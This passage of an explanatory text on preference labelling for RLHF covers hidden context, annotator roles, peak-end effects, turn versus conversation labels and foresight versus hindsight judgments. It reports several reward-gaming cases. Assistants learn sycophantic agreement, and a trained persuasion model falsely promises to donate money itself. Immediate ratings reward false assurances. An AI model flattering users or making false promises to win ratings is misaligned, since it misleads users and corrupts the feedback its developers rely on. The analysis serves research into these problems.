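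The company that manages the annotators may also affect the scores. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators mostly gave clear verdicts, while Translated's gave more scores near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier, which would make the responses closer in quality.

Some rules prevent any label from being recorded. Wang and colleagues' annotators had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, and any question that needed information from after July 2024. The student's laptop question might have been skipped too, since a good answer depended on that week's prices.

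Annotators can also follow rules during live collection. The Polish annotators used almost the same list of priorities in their live dialogues as in their rankings. But someone choosing between two responses while using ChatGPT for their own work has no such list.

Even detailed ranking instructions may not prevent every unwanted habit in the trained model. Polish emails, unlike English ones, have no comma between the closing phrase and the signature. PLLuM's developers had taught their models this and other email conventions with fewer than 100 handwritten examples. Pęzik and colleagues report that training on the preference data then brought back some English habits, including in email punctuation, because many of the preferred responses came from models trained mostly on English. The instructions told annotators to consider correct Polish only when responses were equally truthful and helpful.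 Annotators had to write their own response only if all four were factually unsatisfactory, so a useful email with an English comma could still be ranked first.

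## What the prompt author knows and an outside reader does not

The person who asked a question knows why they asked it, while an outside annotator has to guess. Researchers use the term *hidden context* for anything, such as a person's experience, budget or mood, that affects which response they prefer but is missing from a reward model's training data. In the laptop conversation, the month the student had spent reading reviews was hidden context.

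### One question from two kinds of people

Suppose many people ask an assistant, in the same words, why their bread didn't rise. Response A goes through the likely causes and explains how to test whether yeast is still alive. Response B only lists target dough temperatures and rising times. Half of the people asking are beginners, who prefer A 90% of the time, and the other half are experts, who prefer A 20% of the time.

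If an outside annotator imagines a random person from this crowd and chooses as that person would, the probability of choosing A is

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55

Collecting choices during live conversations doesn't solve the problem by itself. The bakers now choose for themselves, and each knows how experienced they are. But if the developer stores only the prompt, the responses and the choice, and then pools the choices, A again wins 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, in favor of A. An assistant trained on that reward will lean toward A for everyone, including the experts, who would choose B 80% of the time.

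Taken individually, the bakers' own labels are much better, because the outsider's choice matches the actual baker's in only 50.5% of cases (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45). But both sets of labels have the same totals, so the advantage disappears when the developer pools the labels without recording who was asking.

If the developer does record each person's experience, the same choices give a gap of about 2.20 in favor of A for beginners and about 1.39 in favor of B for experts. An assistant that gives each group its usual favorite will match people's preferences 85% of the time, compared with 55% if it gives everyone A. The survey profiles in PRISM allow this kind of split, but a bare record of clicks doesn't. The assistant also has to find out whether the person is a beginner or an expert before it answers, either by asking or from clues in the prompt. Someone who mentions their dough's hydration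 percentage is probably not a beginner, and an outside annotator can use that clue too.

Outsiders can also hide the disagreement completely. If they choose the response they think most people would want, they will pick A every time. They will agree perfectly, and their labels won't show that 45% of the bakers' own choices would have been B.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns in general when hidden context affects the labels. They proved that it ranks responses by a voting rule called the *Borda count*, which amounts to the share of comparisons that a response wins, averaged over all the alternatives. With two responses, this is simply majority rule. With three, it can go against the majority. Suppose response C is a copy of B with a confusing layout. People prefer B to C 95% of the time, and they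 prefer A to C 55% of the time, just as they prefer A to B:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 95% | 70% |
| C | 45% | 5% | – | 25% |

If each pair is compared equally often, the reward model will rank B first, even though people who see only A and B choose A more often. B leads because it beat a badly formatted copy of itself, which is unrelated to whether bakers want explanations.

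The Borda count also depends little on how much people care. A beginner who can't use B at all may count no more than an expert who finds A slightly tedious, as long as both choose reliably. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. Developers can then treat a wide range as a sign that the best response may depend on something the data don't contain.

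### Judging new answers to one's own old questions

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes an attempt to record some of the missing context. The researchers asked people recruited through Prolific to run a prepared prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT wrote a profile of each person from their past conversations and listed questions they had recently asked. Participants could correct the profile, and they added events from the past month. The researchers used these notes as the participants' "memories".

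For each old question, software retrieved nine memories, and one of three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) wrote two new responses, one with the memories and one without. A language model then picked the 15 pairs per person in which the memories made the most difference. Participants marked which response they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. After removing careless or incomplete work, the researchers kept 821 judgments from 87 people, including 148 ties.

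In this retrospective design, the original user judges new responses after the conversation is over. The user still knows why they asked, so a developer can use much of the prompt author's knowledge without interrupting a live conversation. By then, though, users may have solved the problem or forgotten what made it urgent, and they no longer depend on the answer.

Giving the models more information about the user did not reliably improve the responses. When the researchers told the models to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the response with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9% of the time. When they told the models to use memories wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The pairs were chosen because the memories made a large difference, so these results don't show how often memories help in ordinary use.

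Two cases show how hard the choices are to predict. One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. The model without memories had to ask what "them" meant, while the model with memories inferred that the user meant a film trilogy and suggested three evenings. The participant slightly preferred the response with memories. Another participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The model with memories suggested starting at noon because the profile described the user as most productive then. The participant much preferred the other response, which had a longer schedule and no personal details, but didn't explain why.

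The researchers then tested whether an automated outsider could predict such choices. They used the 291 pairs in which a participant had called one response "much better":

| How the prediction was made | Share of choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always choose the response without memories | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.2 reads the question, memories and responses | 58.1% |
| The same, with written criteria for good use of memories | 59.6% |
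| A reward model trained on other participants' choices | 72.8% |

GPT-5.2 had more information about the user than most outside annotators get, yet it did little better than a rule that ignores both the user and the question. When the researchers combined its verdicts from both orders of presentation, it chose the response with memories in 67% of pairs, while participants chose it in 45%. It apparently treated personal details as a sign of quality more often than the participants themselves did.

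The reward model scored each pair on 12 features, with weights learned from participants' choices. It did much better than GPT-5.2, but more than half of the improvement came from tastes that many participants shared, and outside annotators may well share them too. A version without the three features that concern memories still reached 67.0%, about six percentage points less than the full model. The two features with the largest weights were extra headings and greater length.

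People are fairly inconsistent even when judging answers to their own questions. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, counting a switch to a tie as a change. They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had marked "much better" (74%) but only 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (59%).

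The researchers note that their reward model's 72.8% is close to the 74% consistency of strong preferences. However, a reward model could score higher than 74%. If people choose their usual favorite 85% of the time, two of their choices will match about 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), but a reward model that always predicts the favorite will be right 85% of the time. The 74% also comes from only 46 choices, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

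No human outsiders judged the same pairs, so we can't tell from this study how much worse a careful stranger would have done than the participants.

### How much a transcript tells a stranger

A developer who can't ask the original user can at least show the annotator more of the conversation. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested how much this helps in *Context Does Matter*. They used 40 conversations in which one person looked for a film and another recommended some. Three paid workers per response judged whether the recommendation was relevant to the request and, in a separate task, how useful it was to that user.

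For usefulness, the workers also saw the user's next message. A thriller is relevant if someone asked for a thriller, but it's no use to a person who can't stand the lead actor, and a stranger may learn this only when the user replies. The table gives the workers' agreement with each other, again with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect:

| What workers read besides the exchange they were judging | Relevance | Usefulness (next message also shown) |
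|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the earlier conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the earlier conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Only the user's original request | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Workers who saw none of the earlier conversation rated more responses as relevant and useful, probably because they had seen nothing that counted against those responses. Workers agreed steadily more about relevance as they saw more of the history, but they agreed less about usefulness when they saw all of it. Siro and colleagues found that the history sometimes conflicted with the user's next message, for instance when the recommended film had already come up but the user replied that they would watch it. Some workers based their ratings on the history and others on the reply.

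The user's original request worked best for both questions, possibly because people in these conversations usually wanted the same kind of film from start to finish. It also takes far less time to read than a whole conversation. The student with the laptop, by contrast, mentioned her long days away from a power socket only after several messages. GPT-4's descriptions of what the user wanted worked less well, with agreement of 0.51 for relevance and 0.53 for usefulness.

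Siro and colleagues think workers agreed fairly well on usefulness, even without any history, because they saw the next message. This is plausible, but workers always saw that message when rating usefulness and never when rating relevance, so its effect can't be separated from the difference between the two questions.

They also had no ratings from the original users, so they could measure whether outsiders agreed with each other but not whether the outsiders were right. Workers with no history and workers with the full history each agreed reasonably well among themselves about usefulness, but the two groups gave the same response the same label only about 15% of the time. At least one group must therefore often have been wrong about what the user found useful, even though its members tended to agree.

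Responses to some requests are hard for an outsider to judge even when the prompt describes the user in detail. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, studied the informal tests people run on new models. Of the 51 mostly technical users they surveyed, 82% had tested models this way, often with tasks from their own work. Besides correctness, many checked whether the response was clear and suited the way they worked. An outsider can judge correctness and clarity more easily than whether a response suits the way someone else works.

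Itzhak and colleagues imitated such tests by rewriting standard programming problems as if invented users had asked them. Language models then judged the responses on each user's behalf. For a student with little Python experience, the judges preferred GPT-5.1 to a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, 3% of the time on the original problems and 77% of the time on the rewritten ones. Neutral rewording raised the figure only to 6%.

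The judges always knew about the student, but the models writing the responses received this information only when the problems were rewritten to include it. GPT-5.1 tended to answer the original problems briefly, while GPT-OSS-20B explained more, as a tutor would. Given a description of the student, GPT-5.1 could explain more too. Rewriting the problems for an invented expert developer had the opposite effect, lowering GPT-5.1's share from 91% to 58%. When a question doesn't describe the person asking, labels on the responses may therefore favor the model whose default style suits that person.

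Six graduate students also judged some of the responses on behalf of the invented users. Pairs of students agreed on the better response 94% of the time for the original problems but only 40% of the time for the rewritten ones. This fits the idea that outsiders agree less on more personal requests, but the evidence is weak because there were only eight rewritten comparisons, the responses were long, and some students admitted to skimming. Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The students also found it hard to judge whether a response met technical wishes they didn't share or fully understand. Because the users were invented, nobody could settle a disagreement by asking them.

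### What prompt authors miss

People who know why they asked a question can still judge the answer badly. Someone who asks whether their business plan is sound usually hopes that it is. If one response praises the plan and another points out that the budget leaves out rent, the person who asked may choose the praise, while an outsider with nothing invested in the plan can more easily choose the warning. An assistant trained on many such choices would learn to agree with its users. Lambert traces this concern about sycophancy to John Schulman.

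Prompt authors may also fail to recognize a wrong answer. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) proposes a framework, HALIE, that helps show when this happens. It distinguishes first-person measures, such as a user's rating of how helpful a model was, from third-party measures, such as an outsider's rating or a count of correct answers. It also separates the process from the final result, and quality from personal preference, so an evaluation can cover eight combinations instead of only an outsider's view of the result's quality.

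Lee and colleagues asked 350 people to solve crossword puzzles with the help of one of four models. People rated TextDavinci as the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but its users got significantly more letters correct on only one puzzle and did significantly worse on another. People also rated a smaller model, TextBabbage, as more helpful than Davinci, even though they filled in 47% of letters correctly with TextBabbage and 55% with Davinci. Lee and colleagues suspect that the models' fluent, confident mistakes, such as TextBabbage's answer that the United States had won the 2018 World Cup, seemed helpful.

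A current model would get far more clues right than these models did, but its users could still be misled on questions too hard for them to check. Ratings do contain some information about correctness, since in a multiple-choice quiz, users rated TextDavinci the most helpful and also got the most answers right with it.

HALIE's first-person measures also captured differences that an overall quality score would miss. In casual conversations, people rated TextDavinci above Davinci on most qualities but were equally willing to keep talking to either. Lee and colleagues suggest this was because Davinci's replies were more specific to what people had said. In a demonstration with the message "I have a cat", TextDavinci asked for the cat's name in all five attempts, while Davinci gave more varied replies, some of them odd.

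*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that replacing the prompt author with just any outsider will solve the problem of sycophancy. The paper studies GPT-5.6's responses to Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice. It distinguishes between soothing the person, offering a different way of seeing the situation, and endorsing the person's own account of what happened and who is to blame. A response can be warm without endorsing that account. For example, "That sounds exhausting" is soothing, but "Your sister is clearly doing this on purpose" takes the person's side.

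When Chi and colleagues told the model to respond as a close friend, it endorsed people's accounts more and offered fewer alternative perspectives than it did by default. When told to respond as a therapist, it did the reverse. Ninety-four adults without clinical training then rated some of the responses and found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. They also marked which behaviors each response contained. The majority of these lay raters caught only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had independently agreed on, but they caught 86% of the soothing.

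The study shows that having no personal stake isn't enough to make someone notice endorsement. It doesn't measure what the people who wrote the posts would have missed, because the lay raters were outsiders reading replies to other people's posts. The posters might do worse, because a response that accepts their version of events would seem accurate to them. In some cases they might do better, since they know things about the sister that no rater could. Endorsement isn't always a fault, as Chi and colleagues point out, because some people really have been treated unfairly.

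Even trained judges found endorsement hard to judge. The two annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.40 for endorsement and 0.80 for soothing. Lay raters missed 12 of the 30 instances on which both annotators agreed, even though these were probably among the clearer cases. A developer worried about this kind of sycophancy should therefore ask trained people about endorsement directly, and not expect it to appear in anyone's overall preference.

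### Whose judgment the developer needs

Whether to ask the prompt author, a trained outsider or an expert depends on why that person's judgment should matter to the developer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. As an *extension* of the designers, the annotator tries to judge as they would if they had time to read everything. As a source of *evidence*, the annotator helps the designers learn about the facts or about what people want. As an *authority*, the annotator has some right to decide how the system should behave.

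The roles differ most clearly when the designers disagree with a label. If the annotator is acting as an extension of the designers, they can overrule the label, because it was only meant to reflect their own view. If the label is evidence, they have a reason to reconsider, since the annotator may know something they don't. If the annotator has authority, they have a reason to comply even if they are still convinced the annotator is wrong, as people accept the result of a vote.

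Coyne describes which annotators suit each role but doesn't compare prompt authors with outsiders. The last column of this table extends the argument to them:

| Role | Who should judge, according to Coyne | How well the prompt author fits |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Badly, because they want their own answer |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Only if they know the subject or can test the answer |
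| Evidence about preferences | A representative group, or people who know its views well | Very well for their own wishes, less well for other people's |
| Authority | A random or representative group of the public | Badly on their own, since one user can't decide for everyone |

OpenAI chose its contractors for InstructGPT partly because they agreed with its researchers, and Coyne classes them as extensions. Coyne classes Anthropic's early workers, who had little guidance, as evidence. The people who vote on Arena or answer ChatGPT's comparison screens belong to the public that the assistant serves, but they are not a random or representative sample of it, which weakens the case for treating them as an authority. Coyne adds that the developer would probably also have to agree to be bound by their decisions.

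Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of collecting labels. If a developer wants to know what the public finds offensive but drops annotators who disagree with its staff, the remaining labels will mostly show what its staff find offensive. Coyne also warns that a developer could present its own choices as those of independent annotators and so appear less responsible for the results.

The annotators' role also affects how to handle disagreement among them. If they are extensions of the designers, the designers can treat disagreement as noise and keep the majority's choice. If their labels are evidence about what people want, Coyne recommends keeping the proportions. For the bread question, this means recording that 55% chose A, not just that A won. This is better, but the developer also needs to know which annotators chose which answer.

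Coyne mainly recommends replacing the single overall judgment with labels on different qualities from different people. For the bread question, a professional baker could check the temperatures, the people who asked could choose the response pitched at the right level, and trained annotators could apply the developer's style rules. This would cost more, and the developer would still have to decide how much each label should count when, for example, the people who asked prefer the response with the wrong temperature. Coyne acknowledges that this question remains open, but points out that an annotator who gives a single overall label has also weighed accuracy against everything else, without telling the developer how.

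## Judging each turn and judging the whole conversation

Someone who labels a whole conversation has to weigh the different qualities of each response and also weigh the turns against each other. A *conversation-level label* can be a rating of one conversation, like the scores PRISM's participants gave at the end, or a choice between two conversations.

A developer cannot calculate people's ratings of a whole conversation by adding up their ratings of each turn, because some faults exist only across several turns and people remember some turns better than others.

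### Faults that only show over time

Suppose the assistant had ended every reply to the nursing student by asking how far she carries her bag. The question was sensible the first time but would be maddening by the fifth. A stranger who saw only one of these replies would find nothing wrong with it. The stranger would also miss a contradiction between replies. For example, the assistant could tell her in one message that a laptop's battery lasts all day and in a later one that she should charge it at lunch, and either message could be right.

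The student herself would notice the repeated question because she took part in the whole conversation. But if both responses on her screen ask about the bag again, she still has to pick one, and the label doesn't show that both annoyed her. A rating at the end lets her record that complaint.

*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022) asked paid workers to rate three responses from each of 40 conversations about films, and then the whole conversation on a new page. The turn ratings accounted for 58% of the variation in the workers' overall impressions. Ratings of the whole conversation on qualities such as how well the system understood the request accounted for 83%. One worker found the suggestions good but thought it strange that they kept repeating. The comparison puts the turn ratings at a slight disadvantage, because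 they covered only three responses and two qualities.

Averaging the ratings of individual turns sometimes gives about the same result as rating the whole conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the safety of each chatbot reply, showing it only that reply and the user's message before it. The averages closely tracked the scores for whole conversations. This is plausible for safety, since many dangerous replies are dangerous on their own. But a judge who sees one exchange at a time can't detect repetition across turns, so we shouldn't expect the same result for every quality.

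### How people remember an experience

In a *recency effect*, the latest part of an experience influences people's overall judgment more than earlier parts do. Under the more specific *peak-end rule*, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. The rule goes back to Fredrickson and Kahneman's *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (1993), in which people rated pleasant and unpleasant film clips moment by moment and again when each clip was over. A clip's length made little difference to its overall rating.

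*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) then tested whether this could lead people to choose more pain. Thirty-two students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, they held the other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds and kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most of them found less painful but still unpleasant. The longer trial therefore contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Yet when asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose the longer one, as did 24 of 37 in a second experiment.

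The students mostly knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little effect on their choice. Among the 21 whose discomfort had clearly fallen at the end, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 split almost evenly.

An earlier experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe shows the arithmetic. People read someone else's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes, and judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8:

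| Way of combining the ratings | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 | Which series is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 19 | The longer one |
| Average of the peak and the end | 8 | 6 | The shorter one |
| Average of all the ratings | 5 | 4.75 | The shorter one, slightly |

People were clearly not adding up the ratings. But a plain average also ranks the two series in the order they chose, though with a much smaller difference. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from such research and found the same ambiguity. The peak and the end together correlated at 0.58 with people's overall judgments, but the average of all the moments predicted those judgments about as well. Duration had almost no effect.

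A chat about laptops is also much less intense than cold water. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, review the limits of the rule and conclude that it does best against plain averaging when an experience is intense and has distinct parts. They cite Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), who found in *From Experience to Memory* that the average feeling predicted memories of complex, mixed experiences better than the peak or the end. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that the influence of peaks and ends fades between three and seven weeks after the experience. A rating collected as soon as a chat closes is therefore made while the ending counts most.

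The study with the setting most like a chat is Xie and Li (2026), *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*. Thirty-two students learned a few English words in an app and rated how the session had felt. These ratings correlated at 0.76 with the average of the peak and end ratings, but at only 0.31 with the average rating across all the app's pages. The students rated the pages afterwards, while watching a recording of their session, so both sets of ratings relied partly on memory.

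The wording of the question also matters. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) followed 1,889 people in everyday life and found that peaks and endings disproportionately influenced later judgments of well-being. The size of the effect depended on whether the question was general or specific. Users may therefore weigh the turns differently when asked "How was this conversation?" than when asked whether the assistant understood the request.

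Giving the ending extra weight is sometimes reasonable. In the film conversations, a successful suggestion in the last turn influenced the workers' overall impression more than earlier turns did. That seems fair, since the person had come for a film and left with one. Holding a hand in cold water has no such goal, so a better final half-minute doesn't make up for the earlier pain.

### Five methods and four chatbots

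Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared turn-by-turn and whole-conversation judgments directly. Their chatbots were far weaker than current assistants, but the comparison of methods is still useful. The main one, BlenderBot3B, had 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Its developers had *fine-tuned* it, meaning trained it further, on examples of conversation, and made it write replies of at least a certain length. Smith and colleagues compared it with three close relatives:

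- the same model without the minimum length
- a fine-tuned model with only 90 million parameters
- a model of the same size that had learned from Reddit posts but had no fine-tuning on conversations.

Each paid worker played a character described in two sentences and opened with "Hi!", and each side spoke six times in total. In the first of five methods, the worker saw replies from two models at every turn, chose one and continued from it. In the second, other people read two finished conversations, each between a worker and a different model, and chose the better speaker. The third was the same except that each model had talked to itself. For the last two methods, a worker talked to a single model, marked each reply as engaging, human-like or interesting, and rated the model from 1 to 5 at the end.

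The table shows how often BlenderBot3B won under each method when people judged which model they preferred. For the single-model methods, Smith and colleagues repeatedly drew ratings of two models at random and counted how often BlenderBot3B had the higher score.

| Method | Against the model without fine-tuning | Against the model with shorter replies | Against the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
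| Choice at each turn, by conversations won | 93% | 74% | 49% |
| Choice between two conversations with people | 70% | 77% | 56% |
| Choice between two conversations of models with themselves | 66% | 82% | 55% |
| One model, marks for each reply | 64% | 55% | 59% |
| One model, rating at the end | 71% | 58% | 60% |

The 93% is the share of conversations in which workers chose the fine-tuned model on most of turns 2 to 6. They chose its individual replies 82% of the time on those turns. Counting by conversation makes a consistent advantage look larger. For example, if a model had an independent 82% chance of being chosen on each of five turns, it would win most of them in about 96% of conversations. Smith and colleagues counted by conversation because it separated the models most clearly. The 82% is still well above the readers' 70%.

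For the pair that differed in length, workers judging individual replies chose the model with longer replies 67% of the time, compared with 77% for readers of whole conversations. Smith and colleagues suggest that a difference in length is especially obvious when people see two whole conversations side by side.

The small differences in the table may be due to chance. Each turn-by-turn comparison used about 39 conversations on average, so a result of 49% could easily have been 56%, and 74% could have been 77%. The gap between 93% and 70% is too large to dismiss as chance, and it was even larger when people judged which model sounded more human (93% against 54%).

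A higher percentage means that a method separated the models more sharply, possibly for a trivial reason, and not that the method is more accurate. On the first turn, workers chose BlenderBot3B over the smaller model only 26% of the time, apparently because it returned their greeting less often, which is a basis few people would use to choose an assistant for a long conversation.

### Whether timing explains the difference

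The people who chose at each turn were taking part in the conversation, while the readers were not. Smith and colleagues think this may explain the difference between the 93% and the 70%, because someone who has just asked a question notices when the reply makes no sense, while someone skimming two transcripts may not. The two figures alone therefore don't show that people judge better during a conversation than afterwards.

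The workers and the readers also judged different material. At each turn, both models answered the same message after the same history, so the worker could compare the replies directly. The readers compared whole conversations that different people had steered in different directions. When the weaker model wrote nonsense in the turn-by-turn version, the worker could keep it out of the conversation by choosing the other reply. In the finished conversations, the nonsense stayed, along with whatever the person wrote in response.

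The single-model methods avoid most of these problems, because the same worker judged the same conversation both ways. Here the difference went in the opposite direction, with the final ratings favoring the fine-tuned model 71% of the time and the marks for each reply 64%. This is a reason to doubt that the readers were less decisive because they judged late. However, workers could only mark each reply yes or no on each quality but chose among five grades at the end, so the scales may explain this difference. Marking every reply may also have changed how they rated the whole conversation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing either.

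Smith and colleagues also calculated how well the marks for each turn predicted the final rating. Later turns generally predicted it more strongly, which they interpret as a possible recency bias. Early turns may also have been less predictive because the first exchanges were mostly greetings, which tell people little about a model. Another possibility is that a worker marking the sixth reply, having seen the other five, answers "no" out of irritation with the whole conversation. The last mark would then predict the final rating well even if the worker remembered every turn perfectly.

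Researchers can hold timing constant by collecting both turn and whole-conversation ratings afterwards. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) did this in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, using 1,131 conversations in which one person asked for information they really wanted and another played the search assistant. Soon after each conversation, the person who had asked rated every turn and then the whole conversation. Three outside raters later did the same from a record of the conversation.

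The outsiders found whole conversations harder to judge. When Chu and colleagues reduced the five grades to satisfied or not, the outsiders' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.28 for turns and 0.17 for whole conversations. Even when all three gave a conversation the same grade, the person who had asked gave that grade only 62% of the time, compared with 71% for turns. Most of these disagreements were about whether someone was satisfied or *highly* satisfied. When the researchers merged those two grades, the match rose to 91% for both turns and conversations.

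To test the effect of timing directly, researchers would ask the same person to compare the same two responses on the same scale, once at the turn and once at the end of the conversation. They would also need some participants to answer only at the end, to check whether the first answer influenced the second.

### Which turn earned the result

A developer who has conversation-level labels still needs to know which replies to make more likely. If the student rates a six-turn conversation 5 out of 5, the rating doesn't show whether she liked the opening recommendation, a question in the third turn or the summary at the end. Researchers call this the *credit-assignment problem*. The simplest solution gives every reply in a preferred conversation the same credit. Over enough conversations, a useless reply will appear in both good and bad ones and its credit will average out, but this takes many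 labels, and each label requires a whole conversation.

Turn-level labels avoid this problem but can favor the wrong reply. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well and can either answer anyway or ask the user for details. Someone judging at that moment compares an answer with a question and can't know how the user will react to the question or how much better the next answer will be.

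Lang and colleagues instead train on choices between two complete conversations that start from the same prompt. To divide the credit, they estimate the chance that a conversation will end up preferred:

credit for a reply = Q(conversation so far, reply) − V(conversation so far)

V is the average probability that the finished conversation will beat one by a comparison assistant, given the conversation so far. Q is the same probability once the assistant has written a particular reply. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to recommend a laptop at once or to ask about battery life first, and it wins 40% of comparisons after recommending and 70% after asking. V is then 55%, so the question scores +15 points and the quick recommendation scores −15. Lang and colleagues also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as in ordinary RLHF.

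The comparison assistant starts from the first message, not from the current point. Even the best possible reply in a hopeless conversation has a low Q, because a better assistant would have avoided that position.

In their experiment, a teacher model tried to help a simulated student learn a topic. Training on whole conversations produced significantly better teachers than training on single turns. But a written definition of effective learning determined which conversations were better, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with labels from real learners. According to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), other researchers have adapted DPO to optimize whole conversations too.

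Real users rarely supply the pairs that this method needs. The student has one conversation about laptops, and if she had it again with another assistant, she would already know what she learned from the first. A developer can ask her afterwards which turns helped, as Chu and colleagues did. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) also relies on feedback about turns from the original users, because a rating of the whole conversation can dilute the effect of the few turns that determined their satisfaction. Without such feedback, the developer has to simulate the missing conversations.

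In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) used models to simulate the users. They trained one assistant to offer emotional support and another to persuade people to give up to $2 to charity. At each point in a conversation, the assistant wrote three possible replies and the simulated user answered each, so the conversation kept branching. A conversation succeeded if the simulated user had expressed all their negative feelings or agreed to donate. The researchers scored each reply by how often the branches that followed it succeeded, paired higher-scoring replies with lower-scoring ones from the same point, and trained the assistant on these pairs with DPO.

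Two people judged 160 of the pairs for each task without seeing what came next. Agreement among the two annotators and the simulation's ranking, corrected for chance, was 0.67 for emotional support and 0.59 for persuasion. When an annotator disagreed with the simulation, they had often called the pair a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because annotators "cannot anticipate the further development of the conversation".

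This is plausible, but the annotators could also have been right. They could call a tie, while every pair from the simulation had a winner. If two replies were equally good, only the annotators could record it. A small difference in the simulated results could be due to chance or to a habit of the model that played the user. Showing annotators how the conversations continued would help settle this. If they could not have foreseen the difference, many of their ties should turn into choices that match the simulation.

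One of the pairs also shows that this kind of label can reward false promises. A simulated user had thanked the assistant for information about a charity. The rejected reply was "You're welcome!" In the chosen one, the assistant said it would donate $2 itself, though a language model has no money to give, and asked the user to do the same. An annotator could guess which reply would raise more money without seeing how the conversation continues, but the label rewards the promise along with the request.

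In tests with simulated users, training on the simulated results raised the average donation from $0.58 to $1.29 and the share of successful support conversations from 64% to 80%. The evidence from real people is more limited. Five volunteers used the support models for a week and rated them in 19 conversations. They gave the newly trained model an average of 7.4 out of 10 for supportiveness and the original model 7.0.

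## Judging before and after the consequences are known

People usually rate an assistant's advice before they have acted on it. When the student picked the short laptop recommendation, she had not yet bought or used the laptop, so her label recorded a prediction that the advice would work out. She based it partly on the response she was judging. An assistant can therefore earn a better label either by giving better advice or by making the same advice sound more promising.

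### How a response can raise its own rating

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the problem with two quantities. The *foresight value* of a response is how well the judge expects things to go for the user after reading it. The *hindsight value* is how well a separate source, which hasn't read the response, expects things to go. In plain notation:

foresight value = sum of b(s) × V(s) over all possible situations s

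hindsight value = sum of w(s) × V(s) over all possible situations s

Here s is a way the world might be, such as "the battery lasts until four o'clock". V(s) is how well the user would fare in that situation, given what they decide to do after the conversation. b(s) is the probability that the judge gives to s after reading the response, and w(s) is the probability that the separate source gives to it.

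Suppose the large laptop really has a 30% chance of lasting through the student's day. Buying a laptop that lasts is worth +1 to her, buying one that doesn't is worth −1, and continuing to look is worth 0. If she reads in a response that the battery will easily last, she puts the chance at 90% and buys the laptop. If she reads instead that the battery might not last, she keeps looking.

| Response | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
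|---|---|---|
| "The battery will easily last" | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 |
| "The battery might not last" | 0 | 0 |

If we treat these values as rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, she picks the false assurance 69% of the time when she judges immediately and 40% of the time in hindsight. Training on her immediate choices would teach the assistant to give false assurances. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once someone tries to maximize it.

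A response can change b(s) by changing what the judge believes, but it can't change w(s). Exaggeration therefore doesn't improve the hindsight judgment unless it leads the user to do something that turns out well. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the separate source is somewhat inaccurate, because what the assistant tells the user can't make the source's errors larger.

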